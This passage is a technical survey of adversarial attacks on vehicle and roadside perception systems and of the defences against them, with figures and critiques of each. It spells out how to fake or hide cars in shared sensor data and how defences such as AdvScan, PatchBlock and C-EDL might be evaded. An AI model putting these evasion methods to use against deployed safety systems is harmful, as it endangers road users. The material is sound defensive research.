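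When machines share raw data, the attacker fakes a car by placing a 3D model of one at the chosen spot. They calculate where each beam of their own LiDAR would have hit the model (ray casting) and replace the real points with the calculated ones. To hide a car, they cover it with points from a shape optimised to lower the detector's confidence. When machines share features, the attacker starts from a crude fake of this kind and improves it with one step of PGD, changing only the features for a 5-by-5-metre square around the target.

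A LiDAR produces a frame about every 100 milliseconds, which leaves the attacker little time. The attacker therefore prepares the change on one frame, moves it to where the target will be in the next, and sends it with no extra delay. Preparing the feature attack took 89 milliseconds on a computer in a vehicle.

The researchers tried each attack on 300 simulated traffic scenes with three to five cooperating vehicles, one of them dishonest.

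| What the vehicles share | Fake car appears | Real car disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Features | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Detected objects | 98.7% | 0.3% |

A fake counted as successful if the detected box overlapped the chosen spot at all, which is generous. The average overlap was about half of the combined area of the two, though, so most fakes were probably convincing. Losing 10% of messages at random lowered success rates by 10–20%.

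A more realistic test used data recorded from three cars on a test track, replayed through a cooperative system and Baidu Apollo, the open driving system that also appeared in the LiDAR attacks. In one scene, the victim was turning right and the attacker stood on another road. Using raw data, the attacker made a car appear to cross the victim's path in 76% of frames, and Apollo stopped to let it pass. In another scene, the attacker hid a car coming from behind as the victim joined the road. The car reappeared for the last five frames, too late for Apollo to avoid a collision in the replay. No one drove a car under attack, but the recordings contain real sensor and position errors that the simulated scenes lack.

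### Keeping partners who agree

*Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) introduced ROBOSAC, which uses a vehicle's own sensors as the reference because other participants can't alter them. The vehicle first detects objects from its own data alone. It then picks a random group of partners, combines their features with its own, and detects objects again. If the two results are similar enough, it keeps the combined result. Otherwise it draws another group, and if it runs out of attempts it relies on its own result.

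Suppose one of five partner vehicles is dishonest. Six of the ten possible pairs leave it out, so a random pair is clean 60% of the time. The chance that six draws in a row all include the dishonest vehicle is 0.4⁶, or about 0.4%, so six draws include at least one clean pair 99.6% of the time. With five draws, the chance is just under 99%.

Li and colleagues calculate the chance of success as

p = 1 − [1 − (1 − η)ˢ]ᴺ

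where η is the share of dishonest partners, *s* the size of the group and *N* the number of draws. For the pair this gives five draws, because the formula treats the two picks as independent. It multiplies 0.8 by 0.8, when the second pick actually has only a 75% chance of being honest once the first honest partner is taken. The error grows with the size of the group, and it explains a shortfall in their own tests.

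| Group size | Chance that a random group is clean | Draws for 99%, exact | Draws for 99%, formula | Frames that succeeded within the formula's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 3 | 3 | 96% |
| 2 | 60% | 6 | 5 | 97% |
| 3 | 40% | 10 | 7 | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 21 | 9 | 89% |

For groups of four, exact counting predicts that nine draws succeed 87% of the time, close to the 89% that they measured.

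Each draw requires another run of the fused model, which took 27 milliseconds on a powerful desktop graphics card. That allows seven draws between frames at five frames a second. At the ten frames a second common for LiDAR, there would be time for about half as many, and a car's own computer may be slower. Much less computation is needed if the partners stay the same, because the vehicle can store which ones passed.

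The tests used one simulated junction with six vehicles. The vehicle under test scored 63.5 alone, 81.3 with five honest partners, and 39.7 with one dishonest partner and no defence. ROBOSAC raised the last score to 77.3, using groups of three and up to seven draws. It also worked better against unfamiliar attacks than adversarial training did. A network trained on PGD attacks scored 75.6 against PGD but 43.2 against another standard attack, while ROBOSAC scored 77.9 and 74.5.

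### Testing partners in halves

ROBOSAC must be given the share of dishonest partners or use extra runs to estimate it. *CP-Guard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by splitting the partners into two groups and comparing each group's fused result with the vehicle's own. It accepts every partner in a group whose result agrees, and keeps splitting any other group until it finds the dishonest vehicles. With 64 partners and one attacker, this takes 12 tests, compared with 64 for testing every partner separately.

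The saving in tests disappears in small teams. In a comparison with five partners, CP-Guard averaged 6.7 tests and never needed more than 8, while ROBOSAC averaged 7.1 and once needed 46. Testing each partner individually would take five tests and find every dishonest one, if the test is reliable.

Hu and colleagues measured, in simulation, how well a vehicle labelled an overhead map of its surroundings. It scored 37.1 alone and 40.5 with honest partners. A PGD attack lowered the score to 14.3, and the CP-Guard defence restored it to 39.3. Against a more finely optimised attack, CP-Guard restored it only to 38.0, about a quarter of the gain from honest cooperation.

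The result depends on how similar the maps have to be. The defence worked best with a similarity threshold of 0.08. At 0.02 the dishonest partner passed the test and the score fell to 26.0, well below a lone vehicle's score. At 0.15 the vehicle rejected honest partners too and scored 37.5, hardly better than it would alone.

*CP-Guard+* (2025) looks for dishonest partners in the features themselves, which avoids having to compare the final results.

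### When honest vehicles disagree

No threshold can fully solve this problem, because vehicles cooperate to detect objects they cannot see themselves. If a car sees six vehicles and an honest partner reveals four more behind a lorry, only six of the ten objects in the combined result match the car's own view. A dishonest partner that adds one fake car leaves six of seven matching, and so looks more trustworthy than the honest one.

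Li and colleagues acknowledged that subtle attacks might get past ROBOSAC, but knew of none. Attacks that alter the result at one chosen place appeared about six months later. ROBOSAC and CP-Guard were both tested on attacks meant to spoil the whole result, which are the easiest for them to catch. Their good scores are therefore weak evidence that they would stop someone from hiding one car.

CAD (collaborative anomaly detection), which Zhang and colleagues proposed as a defence against their own attacks, handles missing information better. Each vehicle sends a map of about 10 kilobytes that marks the road around it as free, occupied or unknown. A partner's report of a car conflicts with another vehicle's map if that map marks the spot as free, but not if it marks it as unknown. The receiver merges the maps and checks the fused detections against them for boxes on free road and occupied places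 without a box.

In the simulated scenes, CAD detected 81–84% of each kind of attack. The paper's summary gives 91.5%, probably counting only successful attacks, since dividing the detections by the successful attacks on raw data and features gives 91.6%. CAD took 92 milliseconds, and in the replayed scenes it raised the alarm at least 1.5 seconds before a collision or hard braking. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 21 metres in that time. False alarms were rarer for cars than for pedestrians, whose small outlines are easily confused with errors in the maps.

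The researchers assumed that the attacker would also send a false map, which makes the result more credible. They likewise let the attacker adapt to CARLO, the earlier check for beams passing through a detected car. CARLO caught 78% of the raw-data attacks at first, but did little better than guessing when the attacker let no beams through the fake car. That attack still worked more than 70% of the time.

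CAD fails if no honest vehicle can see the place the attacker chose. In the simulated scenes, honest vehicles covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim, but a quiet road may have only two cars on it. CAD also has to ignore small conflicts, because vehicles measure positions imperfectly and at slightly different times. An attacker can therefore try to shift a real car's apparent position instead of inventing a car. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes an attack that evades anomaly detection while shifting objects' apparent positions in a sequence planned to provoke unsafe driving. It also proposes a check on individual objects that detects such local changes better.

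### Several dishonest vehicles

With two dishonest vehicles among five partners, ROBOSAC needs 13 draws for a 99% chance of picking two honest ones, and with three it needs 44. But even a dishonest majority can't outvote the honest partners, because the receiving vehicle compares each group only with its own view. Attackers would probably do best to make the fused result differ less from that view, and neither ROBOSAC nor CP-Guard was tested against attackers who tried this.

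CAD is more vulnerable to attackers who work together. Suppose an attacker adds a fake car where the victim can't see and marks the place as occupied, while an honest vehicle marks it as free. CAD raises an alert and drops the place from the merged map, but the victim can't tell which vehicle is wrong. If a second attacker also marks the place as occupied, a majority vote would accept the fake car. Zhang and colleagues concede that voting works poorly unless most vehicles are honest. In their tests, a second attacker lowered the detection rate by about 5% on average.

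Controlling every vehicle around a victim on a busy road is probably impractical for an attacker who has to buy or break into each car, but less so if one software flaw affects a whole model line. A vehicle can still trust what its own sensors detect clearly over other vehicles' reports. In areas its sensors can't cover, it has to either rely on those reports or ignore them.

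## Defences that run on the device

A vehicle that checks its partners' reports against its own sensors depends on the model that reads those sensors. The roadworks camera has no partners, so its model has to work without such reports. A filter inside the sensor, such as a microphone design that blocks ultrasound, stops some false signals before they reach the model, but it can't stop a sticker that the camera records correctly. Either the model has to resist the sticker or other software on the device has to detect it, and a system like Edge-TSR can spare only about five milliseconds per frame for either defence.

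### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, the manufacturer attacks a model throughout its training and teaches it the right labels for the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues expressed the goal as

min_θ E[ max_{|δ| ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The symbols are those of the FGSM formula, with δ for the change to the image and E for the average over the training images. The inner maximum represents an attacker finding the change within the budget that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum represents the manufacturer choosing parameters that keep the loss low even after that change. Nobody can find the worst change exactly for a large network, so the training program runs a few steps of PGD on each image and then adjusts the parameters to classify the result correctly.

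Ordinary training runs each image through the network once forwards and once backwards. Adversarial training with seven PGD steps adds seven more passes in each direction, so it takes about eight times as long. Li and colleagues measured a roughly sevenfold increase. The manufacturer does this training once, on large machines, though devices can also share it over a network. The finished model is no larger or slower than an ordinary one, so adversarial training is the obvious first choice for a camera with so little time to spare.

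The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network only on images made with FGSM, a single-step attack, it classified 95.1% of FGSM images correctly but 0.0% of images made with PGD, which takes several steps.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. *D2.2* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026), a report from GuardAI, an EU-funded project on securing AI at the edge, compares two versions of one network on CIFAR-10. The ordinary version classified 93.84% of unaltered images correctly and the adversarially trained one 86.00%, so the error rate more than doubled. Under a strong variant of PGD, the adversarially trained version kept 49.58% accuracy, while the ordinary one fell to zero.

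That protection covers mainly the kind of change used in training. The same hardened network kept only 7.19% accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which limits the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) but lets single values change more. Stickers differ even more from the training conditions because they change a few pixels without any limit, so a manufacturer worried about them would have to include them in training.

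RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks hardened models by their results under AutoAttack. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues raised its record on CIFAR-10, a task with only ten classes, to 73.7% accuracy under attack at a budget of 8 brightness steps, with 93.7% on unaltered images. Their network has more than 300 million parameters, which would take up over 300 megabytes at 8 bits each, while a microcontroller often has less than one megabyte of memory.

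Small networks trained to resist attacks can be nearly as robust as large ones, but they lose more accuracy on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues trained two networks in the same way, one with layers ten times as wide as the other. The wide one reached 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under PGD, and the narrow one 79.4% and 43.7%. Li and colleagues found that rounding a network to 8 bits after training does almost no harm, provided that any retraining still uses attacked images. A model that fits on a modest device can therefore be expected to resist a strong attack on somewhat under half of such images, which is far better than none but too few to trust a single answer.

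### A guarantee from random noise

Every figure so far is an upper bound, because a better attack may exist. Randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies that Kim and colleagues used for radio signals, can give a lower bound instead. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change smaller than a certain radius can alter the result of this vote. In its simplest form the radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

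where σ is the strength of the noise on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and *p* is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share *p* of a normal distribution lies. With noise of 0.25 and a probability of 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.32.

The proof relies on the fact that the cloud of noisy copies around an image mostly overlaps the cloud around a slightly altered version. In the worst case, all the misread copies lie in the direction in which the attacker moves the image, and a move of distance *d* lowers the winning probability from Φ(1.28) to Φ(1.28 − d/σ). With σ = 0.25, a move of 0.25 lowers it from 90% to 61% at most, and a move of at least 0.32 is needed to lower it to 50%. The proof does not depend on how the network works or which attack is used.

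The radius measures the overall size of the change, and 0.32 is small. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 32 × 32 colour image, shifts each of the 3,072 values by about one and a half brightness steps. On a 224 × 224 image, the shift is about a fifth of a step. Changing every value in the smaller image by the usual budget of 8 steps gives an overall size of 1.74, more than five times the guaranteed radius. A sticker that covers 2% of the larger image and changes each value under it by half the scale gives an overall size of about 27.

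The device also has to estimate *p* by sampling, and certifying a large radius takes many samples. At 100,000 model runs of 20 milliseconds each, certifying one input takes about 33 minutes. Fewer runs give a weaker guarantee. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, the device can be 99.9% sure only that *p* exceeds 93.3%, which limits the radius to 0.375 however stable the network is. Those 100 runs take two seconds, which is too slow for a roadside camera to certify live frames. A manufacturer can certify a sample of test images in advance to measure how often the guarantee would hold, but this doesn't protect any particular frame on the road. Even a 20-copy vote like the one for radio signals would take 0.4 seconds.

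### A guarantee against patches

A patch attacker can change the image in any way, but only within the patch's area. PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) exploits this limit by covering parts of the image with masks. The defender chooses the masks so that at least one completely covers a patch of the assumed size, wherever it is. A typical setting uses 36 masks, in a six-by-six grid of positions.

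The device first classifies the image 36 times, each time with a different mask. If all the labels match, it returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose label differs from the majority, leaves it in place, and adds every other mask in turn. If all the labels with a second mask match the label from the first mask alone, the device returns that label. If no mask passes this test, it returns the majority label from the first round.

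Suppose the network classifies the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, and an attacker then adds a patch. One of the 36 masks hides the patch and gives the correct label, so the first-round answers can't all be the same wrong label. A mask that gives a wrong minority label fails the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. If the mask that hides the patch is in the minority, it passes, because every pair that includes it gives the correct label. The device therefore returns the correct label in every case. The manufacturer can check whether test images meet the condition, which takes 666 runs per image (36 single masks and 630 pairs).

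An ordinary frame needs 36 runs of the classifier, and each mask whose result differs from the majority adds up to 35 more. At Edge-TSR's 35 milliseconds per sign, that is 1.3 seconds for an ordinary frame and about 2.5 seconds if one mask's result differs. On photographs in 1,000 classes, the method was correct on 83.9% of unaltered images. It was provably correct on 62.1% when an attacker could put a square patch covering 2% of the image (about 32 pixels wide in a 224 × 224 image) anywhere. But the stickers on Eykholt and colleagues' stop sign were several separate strips, so no single small mask would have covered them. The guarantee also applies only to the classifier, not to the detector that has to find the sign first.

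### Filtering out patches

Another approach needs less computation. It finds the patch and damages it, but offers no proof that the defence will work. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter between the camera and the model that runs on the device's CPU while the GPU runs the model. The filter needs no retraining and no knowledge of the model.

The filter slides a 50-pixel window across the image. At each position it calculates mutual information, which measures how well the pixel values in one window predict those in neighbouring windows. Windows over adversarial patches had unusually high values. To find these outliers, the filter uses an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the windows into two groups according to their measurements and flags those that end up alone after the fewest splits. If nine windows have values near 1 and one has a value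 of 5, a single split at 3 isolates the outlier, while separating the other nine from each other takes many more. The filter replaces each flagged window with a simplified version that keeps 85–90% of its information, which weakens the attacker's pattern.

The adversarial patch of Tom Brown and colleagues cut the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, from 79.45% to 3.0%, and the filter restored it to 68.65%. The patch cut a vision transformer's accuracy from 83.85% to zero, and the filter restored it to 77.90%. Chattopadhyay and colleagues list accuracies of 35.02% and 30.96% for two earlier defences with provable guarantees, so a guarantee comes with a considerable loss of accuracy.

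| Computer | ResNet-50 alone | Filter, 224 × 224 image | Filter, person detection, 416 × 416 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 0.02 s | 0.07 s | 0.33 s |
| Jetson Orin | 0.06 s | 0.20 s | 0.78 s |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 0.07 s | 0.32 s | 1.38 s |

The filter takes three to four times as long as the classifier it protects. Chattopadhyay and colleagues filter two to four images at once on the processor's cores, which keeps the graphics chip busy but doesn't make any single answer arrive sooner. On the smallest board, a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 19 metres while the filter works on one frame for person detection. That is too slow for real-time use on a road, although they describe the filter as feasible for real-time use.

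They claim that the filter reduces accuracy on clean images only minimally, but they don't report that accuracy with the filter on. This matters because the filter, as they describe it, would simplify the most unusual 1% of windows in every frame, whether or not a patch is present. In a picture of a road, the most unusual window might well contain a sign.

The person-detection results also look like weak evidence, because the tests may have involved a few dozen people at most. Accuracy on one dataset fell to 14.28% and recovered to 92.86%, which match 2 and 13 out of 14. On the other, it fell to 17.07%, which matches 7 out of 41, and recovered to 100%. Larger multiples of these fractions would give the same percentages, so the tests could have been bigger.

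SaliSAM, one of the methods in the GuardAI report, removes adversarial patches from images. It finds the regions the attacked detector reacts to most strongly, traces their shape with Segment Anything (a general model that outlines objects), and paints over them with plausible background. Pikoulis and colleagues tested it with single, double and triangular patches, and with patches on several objects. It restored the detector's original prediction on 78–89% of successfully attacked images from a set of pictures of people, and on 37–75% from a more varied set. On unaltered images, it spoiled 1.0% and 2.4% of predictions respectively. They report no running time, and Segment Anything is a large model to run on a small device.

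No filter can restore what a patch covers. In drone pictures, where objects are only a few pixels across, Pikoulis and colleagues placed plain grey squares of 64 × 64 pixels on the objects. The squares contained no adversarial pattern for a filter to remove, but they reduced the detector's average precision from 0.993 to 0.165.

### Measuring the chip's power use

These filters do not fit on microcontrollers. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) instead leaves the image unchanged and monitors the chip's power use to detect adversarial examples. A processor's power use depends slightly on the numbers it handles, and an adversarial example produces unusual combinations of values inside the network. Attackers have used the same approach to extract secret keys from chips.

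A 10-ohm resistor in the supply line turns the current into a voltage that a converter can sample. Before deployment, the defender records about 100 power traces for each class while the network processes ordinary inputs, and chooses one as the template. A filter keeps only a narrow band around 26.25 MHz, where the chip's activity shows up most clearly. The defender then calculates how closely the class's other traces correlate with the template, which gives the normal spread. When the network labels a new input "6", the detector compares its trace with the template for 6.

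Suppose normal traces for a class have an average correlation of 0.95 with the template and a standard deviation of 0.01. A new trace at 0.94 is one standard deviation away, which is common. A trace at 0.90 is five away, and ordinary inputs would produce such a gap only about three times in a million. Paul and Zuzak raise an alarm below one in 100,000. (Their printed formula also divides the spread by the square root of the sample size. With 100 traces as the sample, that rule would flag nearly two thirds of ordinary inputs, so their results make sense only if the single new trace is the sample.)

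One detector identifies attacks from the device's power trace. It was tested on two microcontrollers running networks that classify digits, small photographs and spoken keywords, under FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks. Across 318,400 ordinary and attacked inputs, it missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms. The power trace of the last layer alone was enough, because the disturbance grows as it passes through the network.

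When the detector runs on the same chip as the network, the two together take 2.6 milliseconds, of which the network takes about one. That is surprisingly fast for the network, since Huckelberry and colleagues' estimates imply at least 36 milliseconds per photograph for a comparable benchmark model. If the real network is slower, the 1.6 milliseconds that detection adds would be an even smaller share of the total. Sending the trace to a second chip takes between 12.6 and 871 milliseconds, depending on the connection. The device can wait for the check to finish before answering, or act at once and receive any alarm afterwards.

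The buyer of a sealed camera could install this defence without the manufacturer's help, because it needs only access to the power line and some ordinary inputs. Locating the last layer in a long power trace takes extra work, though, when the software gives no timing signal. The chip's own analogue-to-digital converter takes about five million samples a second, too few to capture a 26.25 MHz signal directly, and Paul and Zuzak do not report separate detection rates for on-chip and external measurement.

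The paper acknowledges that the detector reacts to any unusual power use, including changes caused by ageing parts, a hardware fault or a model update, and recommends periodic recalibration. The tests used clean benchmark inputs like those used to set the templates, and did not cover printed stickers or weather. A roadside camera in its first snowfall might produce unusual traces for hours without any attack.

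### Cleaning the whole input

Before an input reaches the model, purification tries to remove an attack that is spread over the entire input. Pikoulis and colleagues describe three such methods for edge devices.

LightPure protects a model that marks the drivable road and lane lines in images from a car's camera. It splits each image into coarse shapes and fine detail, weakens the faint detail where small perturbations tend to be, and uses a small network to restore genuine edges. It repeats these steps a fixed number of times. Under attack, it improved the overlap between predicted and true areas by up to 167% for the road and 27% for lane lines, compared with no defence. A 167% gain would raise a score of 30 to 80, for example. LightPure adds less than 0.5% to the model's parameters and runs at 17 frames a second, though Pikoulis and colleagues do not name the hardware.

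DU-AP applies a similar idea to LiDAR scans, which many models process as a two-dimensional image of distances. It relies on neighbouring beams usually returning similar distances. On a Jetson Orin in a demonstration car, it restored much of the performance lost to the attack. The test compared the model's outputs with its own outputs on clean scans, so it shows whether the model returned to its normal behaviour, not whether its outputs were correct. The attack made small, precise changes to many distances, which would be hard to do with a roadside laser. DU-AP does not defend against the flood of false pulses that Sato and colleagues used.

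VisionGuard uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. The device adds enough random noise to mask the attacker's changes, then runs the network repeatedly to remove the noise. The usual procedure takes about 1,000 steps, but VisionGuard uses as few as 30, and a distilled version also uses a smaller network. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the added time per image on a Jetson Xavier NX.

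| Defence | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Strong PGD variant | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.84% | 12.49% | 0.00% | 0.00% | none |
| Adversarial training | 86.00% | 60.1% | 54.18% | 49.58% | none |
| Standard diffusion | 87.16% | 78.6% | 83.14% | 84.59% | 4.70 s |
| VisionGuard | 89.83% | 68.5% | 82.38% | 85.56% | 0.22 s |
| VisionGuard, distilled | 80.63% | 51.2% | 63.64% | 70.48% | 0.14 s |

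Those times are for images of 32 × 32 pixels. On larger pictures of faces, the standard method took over three and a half minutes, VisionGuard 7.6 seconds and the distilled version 3.1 seconds. The distilled version is 68 times as fast as the standard method, but a frame every three seconds is still too slow for a moving vehicle. On aerial photographs, the kind of picture the method is meant for, purification lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 87.14% to 70.86%.

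### Estimating uncertainty

A device could also keep the model's answer and attach a warning to it. The GuardAI report describes two ways to do this with an already trained model.

C-EDL starts from a network that outputs an amount of evidence for each class instead of a probability. If there are *K* classes and the evidence values add up to *S*, the uncertainty is K/S. With ten classes and a total of 100, it is 10%. C-EDL alters the input in several ways that should not change its label and runs the network on each version. It then measures how much the evidence differs between versions and how often several classes receive strong support at once. The more conflict it finds, the more it scales the evidence down. If the total falls from 100 to 20, the uncertainty rises to 50%, but the preferred class stays the same.

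In tests on handwritten digits under a strong PGD attack, the original network accepted over 60% of inputs and C-EDL accepted fewer than 20%. C-EDL runs the network once for each copy of the input, and Pikoulis and colleagues do not time these runs. With five copies, a 35-millisecond classification would take 175 milliseconds.

GUIDE trains a small extra network that reads the main network's internal layers. This extra network learns to lower its confidence as the training images become noisier in stages. GUIDE needs no repeated runs. Pikoulis and colleagues report a score typically above 90% for telling attacked digits from ordinary ones. The score is the chance that a random attacked input is rated more uncertain than a random ordinary one.

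That score is easy to overrate. If the uncertainty values of ordinary and attacked inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, a score of 95% means that a threshold with 1% false alarms catches only half of the attacks. Handwritten digits on a plain background are also very different from images of a wet road at night.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

A camera running at 30 frames a second processes 108,000 frames an hour, so a 1% false-alarm rate produces 1,080 false alarms an hour, or 25,920 a day. If someone attacks the camera once a day for ten seconds and the detector catches all 300 attacked frames, about 99 of every 100 alarms are still false, so operators will stop reading them. SaliSAM raises no alarms, but it spoils 1.0% of predictions, or about 1,080 frames an hour at the same frame rate.

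Combining frames reduces false alarms. Under a rule like Edge-TSR's, the device could raise an alarm only when at least three of the last five frames look suspicious. This would cut false alarms from 1,080 an hour to about one if they occurred independently in each frame. The actual reduction would be smaller because a shop window with a busy pattern, for example, would set off the screen in frame after frame while it stayed in view.

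A detector that raises no false alarms in *n* trials could still plausibly have a true false-alarm rate as high as 3/*n*. Even if all 318,400 inputs in Paul and Zuzak's test had been ordinary, which they were not, their detector could still raise about one false alarm an hour at 30 frames a second. A human operator can tolerate that rate, but it may be too high for a car that brakes at every alarm.

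If the device discards every frame that raises an alarm, an attacker can make the camera miss a sign just by making the sign look suspicious. A discarded frame therefore needs the same cautious default as a late result, which is to send a fault report to the traffic centre.

### Hidden gradients and adaptive attacks

Most of the defences above did well against attacks designed for an unprotected model, but the history of the field gives good reason to discount such results. A common reason they mislead is gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradients that an attacker follows. It made 8-bit models look robust because rounding hid the attacker's progress, even though the models could still be fooled. Randomness in the defence has a similar effect, because the gradient points in a different direction each time it is calculated. A long chain of calculations also has this effect when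 the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 how to get around defences that hide gradients. For a step with no useful gradient, the attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass and replaces that step with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. A purifier returns an image much like the one it received, so the attacker can often calculate gradients as if the purifier had left it unchanged. For a random step, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs, a method called expectation over transformation. The three researchers examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. Their attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

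Defenders then began to test against such attacks, but in 2020 Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry circumvented all thirteen of the published defences they examined, even though the designers had tried adaptive attacks. The designers had often reused a standard recipe without considering what would defeat their particular defence. One defence applied a statistical test to a network's outputs. The researchers evaded it by altering an image until the network's outputs matched those for an ordinary picture from another class.

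Published accuracy figures alone can suggest that a defence is weaker than it appears. PGD is a stronger attack than FGSM, so it should reduce accuracy at least as much, and it does on the unprotected network in the GuardAI comparison. With VisionGuard, however, accuracy is higher under PGD (82.38%) than under FGSM (68.5%), and the standard and distilled diffusion defences show the same reversal. PGD probably did not get useful gradients through the purifier, in which case the 82.38% is weak evidence of how VisionGuard would perform against an attack that did.

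| Defence | Strongest test | Did the attack target the defence? |
|---|---|---|
| PatchBlock | Three patch attacks from 2017 to 2019 | No |
| AdvScan | An attacker who weakens the perturbation until the alarm stops | In a limited way |
| LightPure, DU-AP | PGD on the model behind the purifier | No |
| VisionGuard | Smooth approximation with averaging, on pictures of faces | Yes |
| SaliSAM | Four arrangements of patches | No |
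| C-EDL, GUIDE | PGD, FGSM and random black and white pixels | No |

VisionGuard kept 78.40% accuracy in its adaptive test, compared with 55.73% for standard diffusion. Pikoulis and colleagues attribute the gain to the fixed path VisionGuard follows when removing noise, which they say masks the gradients and makes the attack's approximation ineffective. They present this masking as a strength, but by the standard Athalye, Carlini and Wagner set, it is a reason to distrust the figure, since a fixed path of 30 steps is easier to differentiate exactly than a random one of 1,000. The GuardAI report cites but does not use DiffAttack, an attack on diffusion purifiers that Kang, Song and Li designed in 2023.

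Paul and Zuzak considered an attacker who knows their detector and its threshold. This attacker starts with a strong perturbation and weakens it until the alarm stops. In all 500 runs, the image had returned to its correct label by the time the alarm stopped. But the attacker varied only the perturbation's strength and never searched for a perturbation with an ordinary power trace. Paul and Zuzak's measurements suggest how to search for one. On digits, unusual power traces went together with unusual values in the last layer, and an attacker with a copy of the model can calculate gradients for those values. The attacker could add a penalty for straying from the typical last-layer values of the target class, much like the attack that beat the statistical test in 2020. This might fail, because matching ten values closely leaves less freedom than changing a label, but nobody has reported trying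 it.

The other defences have equally obvious weak points to test. A patch designer could penalise high mutual information to make the patch harder for PatchBlock to detect. Against C-EDL, an attacker could average over the same altered copies of the input that the defence makes and look for a change that produces the same wrong answer on all of them, which would leave no conflict for C-EDL to detect.

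## Defences that use the network

The roadworks camera has little time to run defences, but it is linked to other cameras and to a back end with far more computing power. Its operator can use that link to run a second check elsewhere, change which model is used, or notice that someone is probing the system. Ordinary network security protects the link but does very little against adversarial examples.

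### What authentication proves

The camera can calculate a digital signature for each alert from the message and a secret key stored in the device. The traffic centre checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone on the link changes "limit 50" to "limit 80", the check fails. Encryption stops outsiders from reading the message, and a timestamp or sequence number lets the centre detect an old alert that someone has recorded and resent.

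These measures prove that a holder of the key sent the message and that nobody has changed it since. They don't stop an attack that uses a sticker on the sign, because the sticker misleads the model before the camera signs anything. The camera photographs the sticker accurately, the model misreads the sign as 80, and the camera signs that reading with the correct key. If the image sensor signed every frame, nobody could swap the picture undetected on its way to the model, but a picture of a sign with stickers would still carry a valid signature.

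Defences that use the network need authentication because they send pictures, answers and model updates between machines. An attacker who could forge those would not need an adversarial example. Authentication has limits, though. An attacker who takes over a device or copies its key can still sign any message, and one who jams the radio link can still block the camera's messages.

### Changing which model answers

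An attack prepared on a surrogate model works best if the target stays the same, so a moving target defence changes which model answers queries.

Suppose two models each answer half of the queries, and an attack fools the model it was made for 90% of the time. If it transfers to the other model 30% of the time, its overall success rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%. If it transfers 80% of the time, the rate is 85%, and the defence has achieved little. With ten models, the rates fall to 36% and 81% respectively, so adding models helps much only if they differ enough to limit transfer.

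Voting over frames then moves these rates further from one half. Edge-TSR requires three matching labels out of five. If the model is chosen at random independently for each frame, a 36% rate produces the wrong label in about 25% of windows, and an 85% rate does so in 97%.

Qian, Shao and colleagues (2020), in *EI-MTD*, designed a defence of this kind for edge devices. It has four steps.

1. The back end trains a large "teacher" network, ResNet-101, on ordinary and attacked photographs, which would take too much computation for the devices.
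2. It distils the teacher into six small "student" networks at the same time, while pushing the students to differ from each other.
3. Each student goes to one edge device. A device that takes a picture doesn't classify it, but sends it to a controller on a nearby server. The controller picks a student at random and forwards the picture to the device that runs it.
4. A game-theory calculation sets how often the controller picks each student.

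In the second step, training minimises

L = (1/K) Σᵢ T² Jᵢ + λ · CS

K is the number of students, and Jᵢ measures how far student *i*'s answers are from the teacher's. The temperature T flattens the teacher's probabilities, so that students also learn which wrong classes the teacher rates as relatively likely. CS is the largest cosine of the angle between any two students' gradients, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A change to the input that fools one student should have less effect on another whose gradient points in a different direction. A larger λ gives more weight to making the gradients differ.

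The calculation in the last step solves a Bayesian Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and the other players respond to it. The controller is the leader and fixes its probabilities without knowing whether a picture comes from an ordinary user or an attacker. The attacker may know the probabilities and picks the surrogate that works best against them. If nobody attacks, the controller always uses the most accurate student. When every picture was an attack, it used one version of SqueezeNet 31% of the time and one version of ShuffleNet 9% of the time.

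Qian and colleagues ran the students on six Raspberry Pi computers, linked by Bluetooth to a PC that acted as the controller. The students correctly classified 62.0–68.9% of unaltered photographs from 1,000 classes. The attacker had five surrogates, three of which shared a design with a student. PGD examples succeeded 69–81% of the time when the surrogate and the student belonged to the same design family, and 43–61% otherwise.

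| Who answers | Success of the attacker's best surrogate, PGD |
|---|---|
| Always the most accurate student | 74.1% |
| Always the student that is hardest to attack | 68.9% |
| All six, equally often | 60.4% |
| All six, with the probabilities from the game | 59.4% |

Choosing a student at random lowers the attacker's success rate by 8.5 percentage points compared with the best single student, and the game lowers it by only one more point. Making the students differ matters much more. Increasing λ from 0 to 1 raised accuracy from 27.3% to 55.7% when every picture was a PGD attack. Qian and colleagues also claim that their system is about 15% more accurate than any single student whatever the share of attacks. That can't be true when nobody attacks, because the controller then uses a single student.

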